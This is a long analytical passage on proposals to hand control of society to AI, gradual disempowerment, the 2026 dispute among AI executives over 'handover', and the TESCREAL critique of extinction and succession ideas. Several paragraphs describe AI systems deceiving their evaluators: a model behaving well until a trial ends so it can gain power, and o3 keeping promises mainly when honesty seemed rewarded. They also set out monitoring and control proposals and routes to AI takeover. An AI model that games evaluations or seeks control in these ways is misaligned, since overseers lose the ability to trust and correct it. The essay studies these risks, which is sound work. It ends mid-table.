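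Kulveit suspects that AI systems may now be spreading such ideas. Chatbot characters that claim to be conscious can win people's sympathy, while companies have reason to train their models to deny being conscious. In *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, Kulveit (2026) calls cultural evolution that runs on AI an existential risk. (The title refers to a prophecy in the 1850s that led many Xhosa people in southern Africa to kill their cattle, after which tens of thousands starved.) His suspicion about AI systems would be easier to test than the part of his account about builders. Researchers could have people discuss humanity's future with different chatbots, then check whether their views on succession changed and whether any change lasted.

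## Is handing control to a benevolent AI acceptable?

After a handover, people would go on living, but AI would run the world and take over from humans in shaping the future. Handover is therefore succession without extinction, unlike Shiller's plan for replacement, in which the last people leave the world to machines.

A benevolent AI given control might not preserve humanity indefinitely, because whoever controls a society can also influence how many people it contains. Suppose the AI came to care only about total well-being. It might conclude, as Shiller did, that happier machines should gradually get our land and energy, and nobody could overrule it. People who support handover because they want humanity to survive must either trust the AI to reject that argument or forbid the AI to act on it, in which case it wouldn't have full control.

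### The state as a service

Scott Alexander defended handover in his October 2026 essay *Against Against Handover*. He treats the state as a service that machines could in principle provide, as they already provide others. He describes several versions of handover, from AI guardians with limited powers to full rule by AI. Teslo thinks he favours the fifth, "God", in which people build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned, and ask it to "arrange the world as you see fit".

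The versions differ a great deal in how much people would give up. This rough scale doesn't follow Alexander's own list:

| Role of the AI | What it decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Nothing | Everything |
| Contractor | How to do a job, such as driving a car or designing a drug | Which jobs it does |
| Guardian | How to prevent a few listed dangers, such as engineered viruses | Everything else |
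| Administrator | How to run public services | The laws and the budget |
| Ruler | Goals as well as methods | Whatever the AI leaves to them |

How much an AI controls is separate from whether people can dismiss it. Voters who can replace an AI administrator next year haven't handed over control, even if it runs every ministry, but creating a guardian with one narrow task is a partial handover if nobody can ever remove it.

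It is easier to justify having a benevolent AI protect people than having it govern them. If many groups could build a dangerous superintelligence, human police might be unable to stop them all, and a comparably capable AI might be the only effective defence. People could accept an AI in that role for the same reason they accept an army, and still want to elect their own government.

Supporters of handing more control to AI often appeal to results. Mills (2026) describes their comparison with self-driving cars in *Scoop*, a report for the news site Axios. They argue that people should drive far less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers, and that refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical once AI can cure diseases and prevent disasters better than anyone.

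The comparison applies to the contractor in the table but not to the ruler. Everyone agrees that fewer crashes are better, so a car's safety record can settle whether to let it drive, and the passenger still chooses the destination. Much of politics is deciding what to aim for, including how much freedom to give up for safety, and no safety record can show which choice is right.

The same difficulty limits the idea of the state as a service. Issuing passports is a service, and few people would mind if an AI did it. But a parliament settles conflicts between people who want different things. An AI could find compromises that politicians overlook, but if two groups want incompatible laws, one of them will lose however clever the AI is.

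Setting an overall goal, such as human happiness, doesn't avoid the problem. In *Rule by AI*, Koenfucius (2026) interviews Claude about how it would govern, starting from the difficulty that people don't want just any kind of happiness. Somebody would have to decide which kinds count before the AI could pursue them.

### A slower route in *AI 2040*

Teslo calls *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's proposal, the most concrete account of handover. Its main recommendation is to slow AI development first. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the plan has six authors, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who also worked on *AI 2027*. Larsen said "carefully reasoned interventions" would spread the development of superintelligence over many years, perhaps a decade, instead of one. Kokotajlo said the delay would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems superintelligence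 creates.

Axios lists problems including loss of control over AI, too little time for governments to make policy, and concentration of power in a few countries and companies. A handover to superintelligence would have to come after that decade, when researchers might know much more about how to test an AI's goals. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, officials have little time for such tests because they fear losing a race.

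A decade would help with verification only if researchers used it to find better tests, and with consent only if governments asked people what they wanted. It could also make handover unnecessary, because people might learn to supervise very capable AI and would then have less reason to let it rule.

### How would anyone know?

The most extreme version of Alexander's thought experiment assumes that people have already determined that the AI is fully aligned. Teslo doubts that they ever could. Her doubt matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to give a real AI control, though it doesn't refute the thought experiment.

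Passing a test may be only weak evidence that an AI is well aligned. Suppose half of all candidate AIs are well aligned, and a well-aligned AI passes the tests 99 percent of the time. How much we should trust an AI that passes still depends on how often badly aligned AIs pass.

| Chance that a badly aligned AI passes | Chance that an AI that passed is well aligned |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 50% | 66% |
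| 90% | 52% |

In the bottom row, we learn almost nothing from the test. OpenAI's o3 is a reason to worry about that row, because it kept its promises mainly when it believed honesty would be rewarded. More tests like this one wouldn't help much, since a model that recognises one can recognise the others. Tools that inspect a model's internal workings might help if they became reliable enough.

A mistake would matter less if people could reverse it. A trial period might not expose the mistake, though, because an AI that wanted power would have a strong reason to behave well until the trial ended. After a permanent handover, the AI's goals might also change as it rewrote itself or built successors.

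Human governments often go wrong too, as defenders can reply, but people have usually managed to get rid of bad ones in the end. Suppose a human government has a 20 percent chance per century of becoming a tyranny that lasts 30 years. People would then spend about 6 percent of the time under tyranny. Now suppose an AI ruler has a 1 percent chance of going wrong each decade, or about 10 percent per century, but nobody can remove it afterwards. Over a thousand years, people would spend about 37 percent of the time under a bad ruler. The AI goes wrong about half as often but still does far more harm, because it doesn't die as dictators do.

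These numbers are only illustrations, and a good enough AI would outperform any human government. But a permanent ruler would have to be much more reliable than the governments it replaces, and no one can currently show that an AI comes close to the reliability required.

### Whose consent?

Teslo also finds it hard to see what democracy would mean after a handover, or when most of humanity would have agreed to one. Jack Despain Zhou, who writes the newsletter Tracing Woodgrains, puts the objection in personal terms in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (2026). He was expecting a daughter, describes himself as neither a specialist nor an expert, and wants it on record that "I do not consent".

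One person's refusal to hand control to an AI can't be decisive, because no government has the consent of everyone it rules. Nobody alive voted for the US constitution. But Americans can amend it, and a group that loses an election can win the next one. Legislatures give central banks considerable independence, and can take it back. A permanent handover couldn't be reversed in these ways, so even a majority of 90 percent would be voting away the future votes of the other 10 percent and of everyone not yet born.

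Zhou goes further and argues that no single ruler could represent humanity even in principle. He describes every person, group and AI as a coalition of competing wills. He therefore rejects the idea of a "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's term for what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. He thinks no settlement lets everyone win, so a permanent peace would create permanent losers, who would be right to resist.

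That argument is good against an AI ruler that claims to speak for everyone, but weaker against a guardian that blocks engineered viruses and stays out of politics, because people with very different aims can agree that they don't want to die in a plague. Even so, someone would have to write the guardian's list of dangers, and whoever controlled it would be tempted to add their opponents.

Consent is already an issue in building AI. Lovely (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that a legitimate democratic process would begin by deciding whether to build machines that replace human labour. Anthropic and a nonprofit once asked about 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles that guide Claude, but AI companies decide whether and how to use such advice. Lovely compares Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, to an entrepreneur who invents nuclear weapons and is merely open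 to letting governments have a say.

Executives who say their product might kill everyone can't easily claim the freedom that inventors usually have to proceed without a public vote, as they did with the internet. Amodei has accepted some of this. When a CBS interviewer asked in September 2026 whether he would give the technology to the government, he said he wasn't sure about handing it over but favoured "some kind of joint governance" by democratically elected governments.

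### Would people still have anything to do?

Zhou's other objection is about purpose. He wants a future that lets people perfect themselves, and rejects one that solves all their problems and makes them irrelevant. A friend who had never tried speedrunning the video game *Pokémon Blue* himself asked Claude to optimise a computer-assisted speedrun of it, and had a world record after a couple of days. Zhou also notices the same AI voice in videos, emails and conference slides by people who used to sound different from one another.

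This loss is real, but automation causes it, and it could happen under an elected human government. An AI ruler could also leave plenty of work to people, or even reserve some for them. People still play chess decades after machines became better at it, because beating another person is reason enough. The chess example is less comforting for someone who wants to be useful, since a doctor can't get the same satisfaction from treating patients who don't need her.

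Handover directly threatens one human purpose, governing ourselves. Campaigning for a law would mean much less if an AI had already decided whether the law was a good idea. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Teslo telling the New York Times that handover reverses Silicon Valley's founding myth, which was that technology would give people more power over their lives. The stated aim now, according to Teslo, is to reduce human agency.

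### Losing control without deciding to

Control could pass to AI without anyone choosing to hand it over. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how this could happen without a coup or a treacherous AI. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work, produces the culture and staffs the state, these institutions can run without most people and have less reason to take their interests into account.

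Control can pass to AI through steps that each look sensible. A company that replaces its managers with AI beats its rivals, and the rivals follow. The government then collects more of its revenue from AI companies and less from wages, so it listens more to the companies. The companies use their influence to weaken the laws that protect workers, which makes the next step easier. By the time people object, they may have little left to bargain with. Some governments that live on oil revenue have already neglected citizens whose taxes they didn't need.

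Roon, the OpenAI researcher who mocked hopes of containing AI, already sees this pull in organisations. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he says that it is easy to oppose handing control to machines in principle, but that an organisation, whatever its original goal, ends up hastening the machine future and "giving more of oneself to it". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes a related warning from the historian Yuval Noah Harari that within five to twenty years people may no longer understand finance, politics or science. They could keep all their legal powers without knowing how to use them.

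Voters in a democracy can still tax AI companies or ban AI from certain offices, even if their labour has become worthless. The argument therefore depends on political power following economic power, which happens often but not always. AI adoption has also been slow so far. But as Narayanan and Kapoor concede, people who must approve every action often end up approving them without checking, so gradual disempowerment could happen even if humans still formally approved every decision.

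One way to notice control passing to AI would be to measure how much it has taken over. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo Research wants AI companies to report to the government how much of their own research and development they have automated. Other institutions could run a simpler test by switching off their AI for a week and seeing which decisions people can still make.

### The dispute of November 2026

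Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks many people in AI have already accepted handover. In a lecture at Harvard on October 22, he described a widespread expectation that AI will surpass people and take increasing control of companies and governments, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He said it is a consensus "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they agree that it is good. Ball, who despises this consensus, published the lecture as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), on OpenAI's website on November 18, with a note that the views were his own.

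As evidence against the consensus, Ball says its followers expected too much too soon. If they had known five or ten years ago what AI could do today, he argues, they would have predicted far more joblessness and disempowerment than there is. That is a fair point about speed, but slow early effects don't rule out larger ones later. Electricity also changed factories slowly at first. The Harvard Crimson also reports that Ball admitted he could be wrong. He said that if companies run entirely by AI began to beat those run by people, many basic tenets of liberalism might "have to go out the window".

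Alexandr Wang, who leads AI development at Meta, posted on November 22 that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". That month Sam Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that he also called offering people a cure for cancer in exchange for all their agency "a terrible sales pitch".

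On November 25, Mills reported that rival executives were objecting to an idea she described as common at Anthropic, that people should let superintelligent AI make some of their decisions. Her unnamed sources said that a consensus had developed "among some employees" that people will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority. She cited an old company slide, revealed during a lawsuit, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". She also listed remarks by Amodei:

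- In November 2024 he said that AI systems might one day lead research groups and give orders to humans.
- In an essay that year he suggested that AI might distribute resources in one possible future economy, perhaps by rules derived from human values.
- In February 2026 he said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI.
- That same month he said that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries used them first.

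Mills also quoted him as saying that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He said society should never sacrifice self-determination for efficiency or security, and that AI should answer to legitimate democratic processes. According to Castro, Amodei said the Axios report blurred the difference between letting AI govern and letting it finish a task such as designing a drug. Amodei also accused rival executives of using phrases like "human control and agency" without building anything different. Axios stood by the report.

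Most of the remarks Mills lists concern tasks, so they belong near the contractor in the table. The passage about distributing resources comes closest to government, but he offered it as one possibility. "Free will" is also a strange term for what was at stake, because a person who lets an AI drive still has free will. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Anthropic, found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements and called the framing uncharitable. He noted that Jan Leike, who joined Anthropic in 2024 to work on alignment, had also rejected the silent consensus.

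Williams still thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. The Straits Times observed that the denial didn't address his earlier remarks. It also noted that Amodei said "we may want limits" on AI that builds its own successors but didn't say where to put them. Meanwhile, the newspaper added, Anthropic told investors that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the contributions to its code in September.

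Together, this is decent evidence that some people at Anthropic accept handover, and weak evidence that Amodei does. His critics at OpenAI and Meta compete with Anthropic and are also building AI to do more and more human work. A company gives up very little by speaking in favour of human control. Better evidence would be which decisions each company refuses to automate, and whether it would still refuse if a competitor automated them.

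### Does anyone have another plan?

Mowshowitz agrees that handover is bad and deeply unwanted, but he challenges people who reject it and still want superintelligence. As far as he can tell, every alternative they suggest either involves something worse or would not last long. Competition among several superintelligences may leave people without influence over the outcome, and a small group of humans that controls one may become tyrants. The only plan he knows of that is better than handover is not to build superintelligence. He accuses the companies of "mumbling applause light terms" (phrases that sound good but commit nobody to anything) and hoping that wiser AIs will help solve the problem.

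Four days before he wrote this, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman, Greg Brockman and the company. *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the company wants AI companies to agree on the limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

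A company that kept to this limit would sometimes have to stop. But the limit requires a way to measure how far an AI exceeds people, and Lewis's objection that no such scale exists applies here too. It also requires enforcement, since a company that secretly broke it would gain an advantage over those that kept it. Any stable version would probably resemble an arms control treaty with inspectors.

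The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in Mowshowitz's summary, suggests instead that people use AI to monitor AI, with well-aligned systems staying far enough ahead to keep badly aligned ones too weak to endanger the world. Barak believes that on the present course people will fail at this and quickly lose control. His plan requires a cap on the rate of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

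He is right that the rate matters. On METR's measure, the time horizon of public models is now up to 27 hours and doubles about every 3.6 months. Suppose that people, with help from trusted AI, can reliably check work of up to 100 hours, and that this limit doubles once a year. AI's time horizon would pass the limit in about ten months. Starting at 1,000 hours would add only about 17 months. But if AI's time horizon also doubled only once a year, it would never pass the limit. The starting limits are invented, and a long task isn't always hard to check, but slower AI progress would help much more than a higher starting limit.

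Amodei's position is a similarly partial answer. He wants people to supervise AI that builds new AI, and his company has delayed training its next model, but neither measure settles who should be in charge once superintelligence exists. Ball hopes that people will use AI to become "a man expanded", still human but far more capable. That aim is attractive, but in Alexander's chess example a human partner eventually stopped adding anything to the program, which suggests the aim may be hard to achieve.

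Mowshowitz's preferred alternative, a ban on superintelligence, also has a stability problem. It would have to hold for decades as chips and methods improved, and anyone who broke it could end up in control. *Keep The Future Human* argues that on the present course people will either lose control to AI or hand it over. If so, even an unstable ban might be worth having for the years it lasted. Mowshowitz's challenge shows that opponents of handover need a plan, but it doesn't make handover safe by default. Nobody has a stable plan for handover either, and it would go well only if the first AI to rule was the right one.

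### What have the public said?

Williams calls handover extremely unpopular with the general public. That is probably true, but most polls about AI measure something else. In April 2023, YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were that AI would cause "the end of the human race on Earth", and 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned. That fear could lead someone to oppose any powerful AI or to want a benevolent one in charge to prevent the disaster, so the result doesn't show how many people oppose handover.

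Opposition to the AI industry is also a poor measure of views on handing control to AI. Castro cites a 2026 Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57 percent of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community and 77 percent worried that data centres would raise electricity costs. People could hold both views without having thought about who should govern in 2050.

Koenfucius describes a recent poll question that comes closer. A large majority rejected a blissful and carefree life as "well-cared-for pets", with AI doing nearly all the work and making nearly all the decisions. This suggests that comfort alone wouldn't persuade most people. But the question combines losing work with losing control, and few people would agree to be pets on any terms. Blue Rose Research found that Americans disliked Silicon Valley's visions of utopia, but people can reject those visions without rejecting every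 role for AI in government.

Estimates of support for handover within the field are only guesses. Williams reports Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports it, with more support inside the AI companies. Without a common definition of handover, this figure could include people who would accept only an AI that guards against engineered viruses.

Better polls would ask separately about tasks, power and permanence. Many people might let AI decide benefit claims if they could appeal to a person and it made fewer mistakes than officials. Far fewer would probably give an AI permanent control of the government, even if experts called it safe. A poll could also ask people to choose between permanent AI control and a one in ten chance that everyone dies. The employee who told Teslo that rule by AI was better than what he feared most was making a similar choice, and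 some people who would otherwise reject permanent AI control might agree with him.

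## Are extinction warnings and succession doctrines one ideology?

In *The TESCREAL bundle* (First Monday, 2024), Gebru and Torres argue that people who fear extinction by AI and people who look forward to machine successors mostly draw on the same ideas. If Gebru and Torres are right, MIRI and Richard Sutton belong to the same movement despite their disagreement, and people who simply want humanity to carry on shouldn't count either of them as an ally.

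### Seven movements

In their paper, Gebru and Torres ask why so many organisations are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system meant to handle any mental task. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they looked for the answer in the writings of leading figures, reporting on who funds whom, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. They concluded that seven overlapping movements drive the race to build AGI. In its guide to the paper, the organisation Globaia describes these movements roughly as follows.

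| Movement | Beginnings | Main idea | Some leading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | The word spread in 1957, the movement in the late 1980s | People should use technology to become posthuman | Julian Huxley, Max More, Nick Bostrom |
| Extropianism | 1988 | Intelligence and order can grow without limit, helped by free markets | More, Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Singularitarianism | 1991 | Self-improving AI will soon break history in two | Ray Kurzweil, Yudkowsky |
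| Cosmism | 2010 | Posthuman minds should spread through the universe and remake it | Ben Goertzel |
| Rationalism | 2009 | People can train themselves to reason better | Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander |
| Effective altruism | 2011 | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good | William MacAskill, Toby Ord, Bostrom |
| Longtermism | Late 2010s | The far future matters more than nearly anything happening now | Bostrom, MacAskill, Ord, Hilary Greaves |

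Bostrom appears in four rows and Yudkowsky in three. Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI, also took part in Extropian circles. This overlap is good evidence of a common history, but much weaker evidence of what a young engineer at an AI company believes today. Gebru and Torres accept that many people who work on AGI don't see how close they are to these movements.

Torres (2026) goes further in *The Media Is Failing Us*, writing that every major company in the AI race came directly out of the TESCREAL movement. Torres says the founders wanted a "cosmic posthuman utopia" and that profit became a significant motive only after ChatGPT appeared in 2022. This fits OpenAI fairly well, since Elon Musk helped found it out of worry about superintelligence, but it fits Meta and the Chinese companies badly, because they seem to have had ordinary commercial reasons to join. Even if ideology started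 the race, companies can continue it for other reasons.

### The debt to eugenics

Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves. In the first, followers of the Victorian scientist Francis Galton wanted more births among people whose traits they liked and none among people they considered unfit. The second came in the 1990s, when genetic engineering raised the prospect of changing human nature within a single generation. In Tribune's *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025), Torres told an interviewer that transhumanism had begun as "eugenics on steroids".

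The main link between eugenics and transhumanism is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. But an idea's origins alone don't refute it. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also developed the concept of statistical correlation, and nobody rejects correlation because of him. Likewise, Huxley's beliefs have no bearing on whether a superintelligence would kill people.

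More recent evidence is more damaging. Gebru and Torres cite messages from 1996 in which leading Extropians ranked races by intelligence. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk listed "dysgenic pressures" among the dangers, meaning the fear that less intelligent people will have more children. The Centre for Effective Altruism later tested a system for scoring people by their expected value to the long-term future. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, reported that a candidate with an IQ of 100 would have lost points under it. People working on AI scored highest, while people working on poverty or the climate scored low.

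That supports the charge that parts of these communities ranked people by intelligence. The charge weakens the case for succession more than it weakens the extinction warnings. Someone who says that machines should inherit the Earth because they are cleverer relies on this sort of ranking, but MIRI's five premises don't imply that a cleverer being is worth more.

Transhumanists reply that the old eugenicists had states sterilise people by force, while transhumanists want to leave enhancement to individual choice. Gebru and Torres doubt that the new movement has shed the old attitudes. Parents also may not feel free to refuse gene editing if they believe that a child without it will never find a job. Still, pressure to keep up is a different wrong from forced sterilisation, let alone extermination, and a government can address it without banning the technology.

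The paper's most useful advice doesn't depend on its historical argument. Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can design proper safety tests for a system that is supposed to do everything, because testers have to know what a system is for. They recommend building systems with defined tasks instead. An engineer who has never heard of Huxley could agree, since certifying a bridge also requires knowing what will cross it.

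### From hoping for posthumans to pro-extinctionism

Torres has since distinguished two kinds of extinction, in Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions*. *Terminal* extinction is the complete and permanent disappearance of our species. *Final* extinction adds the condition that we leave no successors, such as genetically altered descendants or superintelligent AIs. Some people who want to abolish all suffering hope for final extinction. Derek Shiller's plan would bring about only terminal extinction, since artificial creatures would succeed us.

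The rest of the argument runs like this:

1. Many prominent people who warn of extinction by AI also hope that a safe superintelligence will let people become posthuman, or create posthumans.
2. Posthumans would run the world, because they would be far more capable.
3. Ordinary humans would then be useless to those in charge, and would still take up space and resources.
4. Posthumans would therefore have no reason to keep humans around.
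5. So anyone who works towards posthumans is in effect working towards the end of our species.

A person could welcome posthumans and still want humans to live alongside them. Torres calls this the coexistence view, as opposed to the replacement view that posthumans should take our place, and considers coexistence "totally implausible". Goertzel has suggested that "legacy humans" might persist into the posthuman era, and Torres imagines them in pens or as pets. Ord writes that reaching our full potential would probably mean changing into "something beyond the humanity of today", but does not say that our species should then die out. Torres calls indifference about whether our species survives "extinction neutralism", and thinks it amounts to pro-extinctionism in practice.

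Posthumans might have reasons to keep us even if we were of no use to them. People look after many creatures they have no use for, including whales and parents with dementia, and posthumans who had once been people might have human sisters and friends. Sparing us could also require little sacrifice. Torres describes a future in which posthumans surround stars with solar collectors. The Earth catches only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so posthumans building on that scale could leave the whole planet alone and lose very little energy.

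The fact that sparing us would take few resources helps only if the posthumans care about us at least slightly. If they don't, even a tiny gain in resources is a reason to take our sunlight, much as MIRI says people stopped trading with horses once they had cars. Torres's fourth step is close to MIRI's own argument, applied to posthumans instead of a badly aligned AI. People who think alignment can work have an answer, which is to make sure that whoever ends up in charge cares about us.

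But even posthumans who cared about us might decide that we would be better off gone. Torres quotes Yudkowsky wondering whether we are "kind of too sad in some ways" to keep around. We would be safe only with posthumans who respected our choice to stay human, even if they thought it a poor one. That requires more than benevolence, and people who promise coexistence should say how they would ensure it.

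The label "pro-extinctionism" is harder to defend than the argument. In a *Call for Abstracts* (2025) for a journal's special issue, Torres defined Silicon Valley pro-extinctionism as the view that AGI or another posthuman "ought to replace our species". Someone who wants humans to coexist with such beings, and wrongly expects that to last, may be reckless but doesn't hold that view.

### The dispute over Bostrom's definition

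Torres also argues that the vocabulary of existential risk hides what its users want. According to *AI Safety, Explained* (Torres 2026), Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" for any event that would prevent a cosmic utopia full of digital posthumans. On this reading, never building superintelligence would also be an existential catastrophe, and to "align" an AI means to make it deliver the utopia. Torres therefore concludes that even an aligned superintelligence would probably end our species.

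Bostrom defines existential risk in terms of the survival and potential of "Earth-originating intelligent life", and this definition gives some odd results when applied to particular cases.

| Future | Extinction, in Torres's terms | Existential catastrophe, by Bostrom's definition? |
|---|---|---|
| A virus kills everyone, and no intelligent life follows | Terminal and final | Yes |
| An AI kills everyone and then only counts sand | Terminal; not final, if the AI is a successor | Yes, because it wastes the potential |
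| Happy machines gradually take our place | Terminal | Probably not |
| Everyone chooses to become posthuman | Terminal | No |
| People live contentedly and unaltered for ever | None | Yes |

The definition treats the bottom row as a disaster even though our species survives, but probably doesn't treat the two rows above it, where our species disappears, as disasters. Torres is right that this would surprise many people who agree that we must avoid "existential catastrophe." In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres makes a similar complaint about writers who use "humanity" to include posthuman descendants.

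Torres's paraphrase is narrower than the definition, however. Bostrom's examples lean towards posthumans, but the definition refers only to potential, and a person could think that our potential lies in another million years of human families, music and science. Torres's account of alignment is even less convincing. A team that trains a coding agent not to break into other companies' systems is doing alignment work, even if nobody on the team wants to live in a computer. Torres does limit the charge to AI safety "as traditionally conceived", which excludes much of the work now called AI safety.

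The best-known warnings also don't depend on a special meaning of "extinction". When Yudkowsky and Soares write that everyone dies, they mean the people now alive. In an October 2025 essay in Truthdig, Torres accused them of hiding a radical transhumanist agenda behind concern about safety. But Yudkowsky has been fairly open about his hopes. In a remark that Torres quotes, he says that if sacrificing every human life were the only way to bring about godlike beings who care about each other and enjoy themselves, and could be relied on to work, "I would ultimately make that trade-off".

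That remark is the best single piece of evidence for Torres's thesis. It shows that the most famous opponent of building superintelligence doesn't object to every possible succession, and would sacrifice an enormous amount for a good one. But he doesn't think anyone faces the choice it describes. He believes that building superintelligence now would kill everyone and leave nothing worthwhile behind, so he campaigns to stop it.

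### Why Torres dislikes the term "AI successionism"

By October 2026, Vox and Olle Häggström had both written about "AI successionism", a term Torres considers dangerously misleading. Successionists want to build AIs that are separate from humans, which Torres compares to "an invasive species let loose on an island". Torres fears that if journalists attack only the people who want such AIs, people who hope to turn *themselves* into posthumans will look like humanity's defenders. Torres expects more public quarrels over which form of pro-extinctionism is best.

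Torres cites Sam Altman, who has said that people will need to merge with machines to survive, and who signed up with Nectome, a company that hopes to preserve brains so that someone can digitise them later. Torres also cites Dario Amodei, who writes that AI might let people radically modify human biology, and that digital copies of human minds might "someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations". Amodei says that such copies carry risks, and Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that our species should die out. Torres is therefore inferring Amodei's attitude to extinction from his interest in medicine and mind uploading, which is weak evidence.

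Torres argues that uploading would kill people. If so, a world in which everybody had uploaded would be one where digital successors had replaced humans, and the difference between transformation and replacement would largely disappear. Software can be copied, so there could be two uploads of you, one in France and one in China. You can't be in both places at once, and if somebody deleted one upload, you couldn't be both alive and dead. Torres concludes that an upload would be someone else, and quotes the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who calls the procedure a "technologically sophisticated" form of suicide.

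Some philosophers would deny that copying is a problem, since a person might survive as either of two later people. Even if Torres is right, the argument applies only to copying minds into machines. Someone who takes an anti-ageing drug or gets a brain chip keeps the same body and is presumably still the same person. Peter Thiel, whom Torres criticises for other reasons, told the New York Times that he would rather keep his body.

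Suppose everyone slowly and freely changed until no one belonged to our species. Nobody would have died as a result. This is hard to condemn outright on Torres's ethics. Torres holds the qualified equivalence view, on which the badness of extinction comes from how it happens, so a truly voluntary end to humanity need not be wrong. Torres also values our species and thinks it should survive and flourish, but one can hope for that without thinking it wrong for people to choose otherwise.

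Torres and Shiller therefore disagree less than the word "pro-extinctionism" suggests, since Shiller wants a gradual replacement without force. They still disagree about whether the replacement would be good, and Torres is much less confident that it would be voluntary. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, Torres describes Scott Alexander as hoping for a superintelligence that transforms "those who want to be transformed". It is hard to say what would happen to everybody else once the transformed are in charge.

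### Shared premises, opposite conclusions

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in the magazine Asterisk, Ozy Brennan criticises the acronym but accepts that it refers to something real. Brennan compares Silicon Valley to American politics as a medieval peasant might see it. Republicans and Democrats think they agree about very little, but the peasant would notice that both want elections, free criticism of rulers and the same laws for all. Similarly, Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it causes deaths, yet both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon get very strange, and that intelligence should spread to the stars.

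Brennan objects that Torres treats these shared assumptions as a shared ideology. Brennan says it is not unusual for effective altruists to worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Dan Hendrycks and Jan Kulveit, for instance, warn of catastrophe from AI and argue against successionism. An ideology that included both extinction warnings and succession doctrines would be odd, because some of its members would be working hard to stop what others want to bring about.

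Torres can answer that movements often split over means while agreeing about ends. That fits Yudkowsky, given the trade he said he would make, but it can't describe everyone who signed a one-sentence statement about pandemics, nuclear war and AI. A survey could settle part of this by asking people who fear AI whether they also want posthumans, and whether they would want humans to remain. Without one, the acronym is more reliable for tracing who influenced whom than for predicting what a given person thinks.

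Torres fears that, under longtermism, a large enough paradise could justify almost anything. Bostrom has estimated that the accessible universe could hold 10⁵⁸ digital people. If each counts as much as a person alive today, lowering the risk of losing that future by one part in 10⁴⁰ would be worth 10¹⁸ lives, more than a hundred million times the current population. Torres asks what someone who reasoned this way would rule out.

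Brennan replies that hardly anyone does. Philosophers in these movements treat such sums as paradoxes to solve, members talk of "getting off the crazy train" before an argument reaches a monstrous conclusion, and their funders spend money on malaria as well as AI. Brennan adds that people who worry about AI usually expect it soon and think the danger is substantial. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone within thirty years can be alarmed without counting trillions of unborn people.

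I find no good answer to that last point in Torres's work.

The threat to the eight billion people now alive is enough to justify the extinction warnings. It isn't enough to justify the kind of succession Shiller defends, in which people now alive would give something up for the sake of a much larger future population. Someone who rejects the longtermist weighing of future lives therefore loses a major reason to welcome succession, but still has strong reason to fear extinction.

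Brennan also accuses Torres of rejecting technological progress altogether, quoting a call to "slow down or completely halt further technological innovation". Even if that is a fair summary of Torres's politics, it has no bearing on whether the seven movements belong together. Brennan's objection about enforcement is stronger. Torres wants a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, but criticises Yudkowsky for supporting a treaty that would allow military strikes on countries that broke it. A moratorium also needs some way to deal with countries that ignore it.

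Torres and MIRI could both vote for a ten-year halt, but they would disagree about what should come afterwards. Alexander wrote in his letter to Steven Pinker that banning smarter-than-human AI forever would consign us to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave", and Torres takes this as proof that Alexander finds refusing superintelligence unacceptable. Whether a person would want superintelligence if it were safe is better evidence of their view of succession than how much they fear it now.

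### Is it a religion?

Eschatology is the part of theology that deals with death, judgement and the end of the world. In *Why Silicon Valley's Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You*, Bucar (2026) applies the word to tech leaders' beliefs about the future, and argues that these beliefs shape how AI is developed out of public view. Torres claims in Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology* that beliefs about the last days have driven many of the most significant events in history.

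The likeness is closer for some beliefs about AI than for others.

| Common feature of beliefs about the end | Extinction warnings | Succession doctrines |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary history is about to stop | Often | Often |
| A power far above us decides what follows | Yes | Yes |
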